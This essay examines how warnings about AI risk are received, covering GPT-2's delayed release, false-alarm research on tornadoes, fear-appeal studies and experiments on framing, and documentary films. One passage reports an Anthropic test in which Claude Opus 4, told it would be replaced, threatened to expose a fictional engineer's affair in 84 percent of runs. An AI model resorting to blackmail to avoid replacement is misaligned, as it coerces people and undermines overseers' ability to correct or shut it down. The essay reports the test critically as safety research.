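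OpenAI's delayed release of GPT-2 looked like a false alarm to anyone who remembered the headlines. OpenAI itself had been more careful, describing the delay as an experiment in how to release such models responsibly. People later used more capable models for fake articles and scams, so OpenAI was partly right about the danger but wrong about which model would bring it. When Anthropic held back Mythos in 2026, people who remembered GPT-2 had good reason to be suspicious. Jack Clark, who had defended the GPT-2 decision as OpenAI's policy director, was by then a co-founder of Anthropic. But the danger was real this time, so GPT-2 was a poor precedent for judging the warning about Mythos.

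The second story aired in April 2023, when the CBS program *60 Minutes* reported that a Google model had adapted on its own to Bengali, a language it "was not trained to know". James Manyika, a Google executive, said on the program that after very little prompting the model could translate all of Bengali. Margaret Mitchell, who had helped lead Google's work on AI ethics, soon pointed out that Google's own paper on the model, PaLM, listed Bengali in its training data. Bengali made up only a few hundredths of a percent of that data, but this still came to something like 200 million of the 780 billion word fragments. Google explained that the model had learned from Bengali text but that nobody had trained it to translate. That is still interesting, but much less eerie than a model learning a language without any examples of it.

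The third story is about the blackmail test that *The AI Doc* later described loosely. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that its testers had told Claude Opus 4 to act as an assistant at an invented company. They gave it emails implying that another system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. They had designed the situation so that the model could do little except accept its replacement or threaten to expose him. When the emails implied that the new system shared Claude's values, Claude chose blackmail in 84 percent of runs.

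TechCrunch reported in its headline that the model turned to blackmail when engineers tried to take it offline, and the BBC's headline was similar. Both articles explained the test, but their headlines left out that the company, the engineer and the affair were all fictional, which made the test look like a real incident. Many people see only the headline, and those who later learn about the setting may feel tricked, even though an artificial test can still be useful, as a crash test is.

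In each case, the company that made the model had already published a more accurate account, so readers who felt misled had more reason to distrust headlines and television interviews than to distrust the research. Few readers have time to make that distinction, so they may reasonably discount the next frightening story about AI before they know its source. But they would be wrong to conclude from an exaggerated story that the danger itself is small.

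### Do false alarms stop people listening?

In the false-alarm effect, people respond less to warnings after earlier ones turn out to be false. The best evidence comes from tornadoes, because American forecasters issue many warnings and anyone can see whether a tornado followed. For years, about three in four of these warnings were false alarms.

The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that they killed more people in places where a larger share of warnings were false alarms. When that share was higher by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between places, expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher.

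JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and found that the false-alarm rate in a person's county did not predict whether they would take shelter. People also overestimated the accuracy of the warnings, and their guesses were unrelated to the local record. Joseph Trainor and colleagues also found that people's guesses didn't match the record, but in their survey, people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action.

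It is unclear how a false-alarm rate could change the behavior of people who don't know the rate. They may be reacting to the sirens they remember, or places with many false alarms may differ in some other way that makes tornadoes deadlier. Surveys record only what people say they would do, and someone who says they would take shelter may go out to look at the sky instead. False alarms probably do make people less responsive in some places, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that a few of them make everybody stop listening.

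Nobody knows how closely people's response to AI warnings resembles their response to tornado warnings. A tornado warning comes from one agency, covers a particular area and expires within about an hour, so people can learn how often the agency is right. Warnings about AI come from companies, professors, campaigners and film directors, and many give no date for the predicted harm. One group's mistake may therefore damage another's reputation. A viewer who remembers Elon Musk's five-year deadline may trust Geoffrey Hinton less, although Hinton had nothing to do with it.

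### Warnings that people heed

A warning can also look false because people acted on it. Programmers had long saved computer memory by storing years as two digits, and in the 1990s experts warned that on 1 January 2000 many computers would read "00" as 1900. By common estimates, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing the problem. The date passed with few serious failures, and many people decided the warnings had been a hoax.

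Their best evidence was that countries such as Italy had prepared much less and also had little trouble. Defenders of the repairs reply that these countries depended less on computers, used software that manufacturers elsewhere had already fixed, and could fix small faults as they appeared. The bug was real. In Sheffield, in northern England, it caused a hospital computer to get women's ages wrong, and about 150 pregnant women received incorrect results from a test for Down's syndrome. But some of the spending was probably unnecessary, and the predictions of general collapse were too strong.

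The absence of a disaster is much weaker evidence against a warning when people have acted on it. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a warning is sound. If it is, the chance of disaster is 80 percent when nobody acts and 10 percent when people do. If it isn't, there will be no disaster either way. When no disaster happens, her confidence in the warning should fall to about 17 percent if nobody acted, but only to about 47 percent if people did.

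OpenAI decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. If the company never releases it, outsiders won't learn how much damage the model would have done, and some will remember it as another GPT-2.

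## How framing changes belief, credibility and support for action

People who warn about AI can choose whether to talk about extinction or jobs, and whether to finish with a death toll or a plan. The results of studies testing these choices seem to conflict. In one experiment, a frightening article raised people's estimates of the danger more than a hopeful one did. In another, people ranked messages about extinction last. Most of the conflict comes from measuring different things, because someone can believe a warning without trusting the article it came from, supporting a new law or signing a petition.

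### Threat and efficacy

Psychologists have studied fear appeals since the early 1950s, mostly in health campaigns. In 1953 Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach described how people defend themselves against a message that makes them anxious. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, people may stop paying attention, turn against the messenger, or avoid the subject afterwards by forgetting it or playing it down. Some viewers who accuse a filmmaker of fear-mongering may be defending themselves in this way, though the accusation can also be fair.

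A later theory, the extended parallel process model, tries to explain when people act on a warning and when they resist it. According to *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions*, their reaction depends on how serious the threat seems and on efficacy, their belief that a proposed response would work and that they can carry it out. When threat and efficacy are both high, people try to control the danger. When the threat is high but efficacy is low, they try to control their fear instead, by avoiding or rejecting the message.

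Suppose a leaflet tells villagers that their well water contains arsenic and that a $30 filter will remove it. The theory predicts that many will buy the filter. If the leaflet instead says that no filter works and offers no other solution, the theory predicts that many will decide the water is probably fine.

Warnings about extinction from AI often describe a danger without giving people a way to reduce it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver, told a reporter that he couldn't do anything to control AI, an example of low efficacy, or the sense that one's actions won't make a difference. *The AI Doc* ends with a code that takes viewers to a campaign website, but this addresses the problem only if they believe that visiting it could affect what OpenAI does.

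*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined experiments on 248 samples totaling 27,372 people. Each experiment compared people who saw a fear appeal with people who saw a milder message or none. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behavior in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. If the responses follow a bell curve, a typical person who saw the fear appeal was more persuaded than about 61 percent of the comparison group, where 50 percent would mean no effect.

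Fear appeals had an average effect of 0.43 when they included a statement about efficacy and 0.21 when they didn't. Efficacy statements helped, as the theory predicts, but fear appeals without them still tended to persuade people. Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that very frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones, though that comparison used only 21 groups. Messages that mentioned death were not reliably less effective than others, which is another reason to doubt that fear of death explains why people reject warnings about AI.

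Tannenbaum and colleagues concluded that nobody had identified any circumstances in which fear appeals backfire. This is true of their averages but not of every experiment. In one group of 45 people committed to driving after drinking, a fear appeal moved attitudes a standard deviation in the direction opposite to the one intended. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes an experiment by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues in which pictures of sick children, meant to promote vaccination, strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism.

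Researchers still disagree about whether fear appeals work, as *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* recounts, partly because few have measured what people do afterward. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals improved attitudes and, to a lesser extent, intentions. Only one of the 54 measured behavior, and in that experiment adding a fear appeal to the information did not make people more likely to get a tetanus vaccine.

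The part of efficacy a message addresses also matters. In *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) analyzed 158 comparisons and found that fear appeals worked better when they included a statement that the recommended action would be effective. They found no added benefit from telling people that they were capable of taking it. But only one study varied that reassurance separately, so it may still help. For AI, this suggests that campaigners should explain why a law would reduce the danger before telling people how easy it is to write to their representative.

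About 80 percent of the messages in this second analysis concerned health, which is an imperfect guide to AI because no individual can protect herself from a superintelligence the way a smoker can by quitting. The closest subjects Tannenbaum and colleagues covered were the environment and society, with only 13 groups. The average effect there was 0.24, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 0.45.

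### Do frightening messages change beliefs?

The clearest evidence about tone in AI warnings comes from a master's dissertation that Johanna wrote at the University of Oxford and summarized on a forum for effective altruists. She randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups each read a different article about how future AI might cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by escaping control. The fearful article covered only the risks, the hopeful one emphasized promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope. The control group read none of these.

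She then asked people to rate the existential risk from AI from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). The fearful article produced the highest ratings, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. Among those who read the fearful article, 9 percent chose 7, compared with 2 percent of the control group, and the share who chose 1 was a third of the control group's.

Random assignment makes it likely that the articles caused these differences, but Johanna tested only one article for each tone, so something other than fear, such as a clearer example, might explain part of the result. She also warned that she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses and that her statistical analysis was "a bit of a mess". The effect on perceived risk is among her more reliable findings, because it appeared in every measure of existential risk she used.

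The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to make the public aware of such risks, tested real news reports instead. In April 2023 it showed each of 350 Americans one of seven articles or videos, with 50 people per item. Before and after, participants named the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next century. They also estimated the chance that AI would cause it and rated their concern from 0 to 10.

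On average, every item raised both the estimates and the level of concern. Eliezer Yudkowsky's article in *Time*, which called for governments to shut AI development down, raised the average estimate most, by 11 percentage points. Interviews with Stuart Russell on CNN and Gary Marcus on CNBC each raised it by 9 points. Another *Time* article, by Roman Yampolskiy and the Observatory's director, Otto Barten, raised it by about 4 points.

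Yudkowsky's article was among the most alarming of the seven, but its success doesn't show that the most extreme warning works best, because the items also differed in author, length, argument and format. Longer articles tended to raise awareness of AI more than shorter ones, and longer videos slightly more than shorter videos, with exceptions in both cases. Video had no consistent advantage over text. Fox News's video raised the average estimate of the chance of extinction by about twice as much as its article did, but raised concern slightly less.

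The Observatory also had no control group. Someone who has just read about AI causing extinction may add it to her list because it is fresh in her mind, or because she has guessed what the researchers are looking for. An article about asteroids would probably have moved asteroids up the list too. The researchers measured everything in one sitting, so their results don't show whether anyone still held the new belief a week later.

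Kestin and Soares used a similar method at their Harvard event in March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then Kestin questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the idea that language models might understand human values because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions. Among the 89 people who completed surveys before and after, the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similar loss of power rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of these people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it, and 54 stayed in the same range.

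The newcomers changed their minds most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, for an average increase of 12 points. People who had heard a great deal raised theirs by 3 points on average. None of the ten self-described experts raised an estimate, and two lowered theirs. All these groups started with similar estimates, so the newcomers weren't simply catching up with better-informed people.

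A plausible explanation is that newcomers were hearing the argument for the first time, while experts had already taken it into account. This would fit Severin Field's small experiment, in which short readings had no clear effect on AI experts. But a good speaker who thought the danger was small might just as easily have lowered newcomers' estimates by 12 points, and nobody at Harvard tested that.

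Some of the Harvard increase may also reflect politeness or social pressure, even though the surveys were anonymous. Forty of the 129 people who completed the first survey didn't complete the second, and they may have been less impressed than those who did. Soares co-wrote both the book under discussion and the study of its effect on the audience. These limitations don't show that the change was false, but they are a reason not to expect a 6-point rise from every public talk.

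### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Emily Bender and other critics argue that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi tested this idea in three experiments with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025).

The researchers randomly assigned participants to see five headlines with short summaries about AI as an existential threat, five about its immediate harms, five about its benefits, or, in the control group, none. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

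The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. An increase of 0.25 is equivalent to one person in four moving up a point while everyone else's rating stays the same. This is a small change, but people saw only five headlines.

In the experiments, reading about existential risk did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harm too. The main evidence that existential warnings distract from immediate harms came from the second experiment, where readers rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference did not appear in the third and largest experiment.

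That single result needs caution because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none of the effects existed, about three of the tests would be expected to pass the usual significance threshold by chance. After the researchers corrected for this, the fall of 0.42 narrowly missed the threshold, so they had good reason to repeat the test before drawing a conclusion.

Participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had seen, but they rated the impact of both about the same. If everyone took "existential" literally, human extinction should have scored far above job losses or biased decisions. Some participants may have given both a high number without comparing them, or may not have imagined anything as final as extinction.

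These experiments are good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people stop caring about bias or unemployment. They are weaker evidence about attention. Someone who thinks both dangers are serious still has only one vote and limited time to read the news. The distraction argument is also often about politicians and journalists, who must choose which laws to write and which stories to cover, and a survey of the public can't test those choices. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes described the result more carefully than her article's title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

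### Credibility and trust

Frightening people can make a message less credible even when it changes their beliefs. Johanna asked her readers to rate the article's credibility, meaning how believable and accurate they found it, and the fearful article scored lowest. In her analysis, the fear it aroused raised readers' estimates of risk. Its lower credibility only partly offset that increase, so the article still had the largest overall effect on perceived risk.

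The fearful article may have had low credibility because it left out everything people were doing about the danger. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) cites earlier research showing that people generally trust one-sided messages less than two-sided ones. If the omission was the reason, a writer could lose less trust by describing the same danger along with what critics say and what engineers are trying. Johanna's experiment can't confirm this, because her hopeful and mixed articles differed from the fearful one in mood as well as in balance.

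Trust in the publisher may matter too. In the Existential Risk Observatory study, more than 80 percent of participants shown an item from the Economist, CNBC, CNN or *Time* had some trust in that source. For the two Fox News items, the figures were 55 and 62 percent. After seeing the Economist's video, 52 percent of viewers moved AI up their list of extinction threats or added it, compared with about 30 percent after each Fox item.

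The Observatory suggests that trusted publishers change more minds. This is plausible, but with 50 people in each group, chance could produce a gap of about 19 points between two groups, and most of the gaps were smaller than that. The content also differed, since the Fox video reported on the White House's response to concerns about AI, while the CNN item was an interview with an expert who explained the danger. To isolate the effect of trust, researchers would have to show people the same report under different publishers' names.

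No published experiment seems to have tested how a frightening AI warning affects trust in the person who gives it. So nobody knows whether viewers who hear Geoffrey Hinton give a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction trust him more for giving a number or less because the number sounds wild. It is also unknown whether an alarming film makes its audience less willing to believe a calmer scientist the following month. Researchers could give people the same warning from a professor, a company head or a campaigner, then give them a second warning later and see who still takes it seriously.

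### Support for regulation and a pause

Campaigners usually want people to support a policy as well as believe in a danger. Johanna asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. All three of her articles increased support compared with the control group. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were too small to rule out chance. According to an automatically generated summary on the forum, however, a hopeful appeal "creates greater support for AI regulation".

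People who felt more fear were more likely to support regulation, whichever article they had read. The hopeful article aroused less fear but apparently made up for it by being more credible and by convincing more readers that regulation would be effective, rather than by making them feel hopeful. People were more willing to support a response they thought would work, which is close to what fear-appeal theory predicts.

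The pattern could have another cause. Johanna randomly assigned the articles, but not people's feelings or their faith in regulation. Someone who already trusted government agencies might have found the hopeful article more believable and regulation more promising, and would have supported the agency anyway. A better test would use two versions of the same warning, one of which included evidence that regulation had reduced a similar danger.

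Support for a six-month pause in some AI development followed a different pattern. The fearful article increased it most, and hope reduced it. A pause is an emergency measure, so someone who has just read that engineers are making progress on safety may see little need for one, though she could still want an agency to check their work. Women and older people were more likely to support a pause, whichever article they read.

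These results give campaigners for a pause a reason to leave out good news. The resulting support is not evidence that a pause is necessary, because the fearful article left out information relevant to the decision. Companies that want to avoid a pause have the opposite incentive and could exaggerate how well their safety work is going.

At Harvard, the share of people who strongly agreed that reducing extinction risk should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 percent, a large rise for an audience that mostly agreed already. But Kestin and Soares didn't ask whether people would support a law, and someone can agree that reducing the risk should be a priority without supporting one.

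### Which message makes people act?

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. They tested three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

The researchers used best–worst scoring, which makes people choose between messages instead of rating each one. This keeps people from rating everything highly. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. People saw each message about three times on average, so the researchers could also compare messages that had not appeared together.

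Extinction scored lowest overall, and jobs and children scored highest, but the results varied more between groups than the researchers' summary suggests. Extinction ranked last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of the six among people aged 18 to 24.

A message with a low score may still persuade people. In a hypothetical example, 100 people in each of two towns see the same four messages and choose the best and worst. The two towns make identical choices. A researcher then finds out how many people would sign a petition after reading each message on its own.

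| Message about | Chosen as best | Chosen as worst | Best minus worst | Would sign in Town A | Would sign in Town B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 45 | 5 | +40 | 70 | 12 |
| Children | 35 | 10 | +25 | 68 | 10 |
| Weapons | 15 | 25 | −10 | 64 | 6 |
| Extinction | 5 | 60 | −55 | 60 | 2 |

Suppose that 40 people in Town A would have signed without reading a message. The extinction message ranks last there by a wide margin but still gains 20 signatures. Suppose that 12 people in Town B would have signed anyway. The top-ranked message there, about jobs, gains no signatures, and the extinction message loses 10. Best–worst scores can't distinguish the two towns, because the scores always add up to zero and some message has to come last, however persuasive it is.

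The test by Trippenbach and colleagues doesn't contradict the finding that frightening articles raise people's estimates of extinction risk. Someone may become more worried after reading about extinction and still find a message about her children's safety more compelling. The test's ranking of messages is useful to a campaigner who has room for only one, but it doesn't show whether that message is better than no message. To find that out, the researchers would have needed a group that saw no message, and ideally a real petition.

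An average can also hide the few very committed people on whom early campaigns often depend. In the invented towns, five people in each hundred chose extinction as the best message. If those five would each volunteer every weekend, a movement might gain more from them than from 45 people who would sign a petition about jobs and do nothing more.

In their results, messages about jobs and children did better when they stressed a risk than when they appealed to consensus or told a vivid story, so the results don't show that fear itself puts people off either. People seemed to respond to threats they could picture happening to their own families. Jobs was the winning theme, but in the group discussions participants rarely connected their worry about jobs to politics, and often thought it was their own responsibility to retrain. Messages about jobs may therefore be better at getting people's attention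 than at getting them to demand a law.

Johanna also asked whether people intended to take smaller steps in the next six months, such as looking for more information or starting a conversation about AI risk. Both the fearful and the hopeful article increased these intentions compared with the control group. The effects were fairly small, and strong feelings of fear or hope seemed to strengthen the intentions. She didn't check whether anyone later had such a conversation.

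Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to start with harms people already recognize and use the resulting pressure to get broader rules. For instance, public anger about chatbots and suicide might lead to mandatory testing before models are released, independent audits and legal liability for developers. These measures could also reduce larger dangers. The researchers admit that such a campaign might stall after winning a minor rule, such as age limits for chatbots. An age limit could protect some children but wouldn't stop an AI agent from hacking a power company.

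### How long do a film's effects last?

Trippenbach and colleagues cite *An Inconvenient Truth* and *The Day After*, a 1983 television drama about nuclear war, as films that mobilized the public. Studies of the two films have found more mixed results.

The psychologist Jessica Nolan found that watching *An Inconvenient Truth* increased people's knowledge of global warming, their concern about it and their willingness to reduce their own emissions. But she also found that this willingness didn't necessarily lead them to act.

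The economist Grant Jacobsen used a better measure of behavior, purchases of carbon offsets, which are payments to projects that reduce emissions elsewhere. In the two months after the film's release, purchases rose by about 50 percent in areas within ten miles of a showing, relative to areas farther away. He found little evidence that people who bought offsets because of the film bought them again a year later.

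Cinemas may have chosen to show Gore's film in places where people were already becoming more concerned about the climate. But the two kinds of area had similar buying patterns at other times, so this is less likely to explain the whole rise. The film probably caused some people to spend money, but not to form a habit. This roughly fits the research on fear appeals, which Tannenbaum and colleagues found were about twice as effective for one-time actions as for repeated ones.

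In November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, an ABC film about people in Kansas and Missouri before and after a nuclear attack. William Adams and colleagues polled the public around the time of the broadcast and found little change in opinions about nuclear war and arms policy. Most viewers already knew that nuclear war would be terrible, and weeks of publicity had told them what the film would show, so they may have learned little from it.

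The film may have had more effect on Ronald Reagan, who saw it before it aired and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Four years later he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union to eliminate a whole class of nuclear missiles. Nobody can say how much the film contributed, since Reagan already disliked nuclear weapons and Soviet policy had changed in the meantime. But polls of the general public would not detect this kind of influence on a single leader.

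No controlled test of an AI documentary appears to have been published, even though the Existential Risk Observatory called for research on documentaries in 2023. The effect of *The AI Doc* on its viewers' beliefs is therefore unknown. Findings from short articles are a poor guide to the effect of a film that lasts more than an hour and has music, sympathetic characters and a storyline about an expected baby. Reviews are no better a guide, because the viewers who write them are self-selected.

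To test the film's effects, researchers could randomly assign people to watch either *The AI Doc* or an unrelated documentary, then survey them that day and again six months later. The surveys should cover how likely they think extinction is, whether they trust the people in the film, which policies they support and what they have done since.
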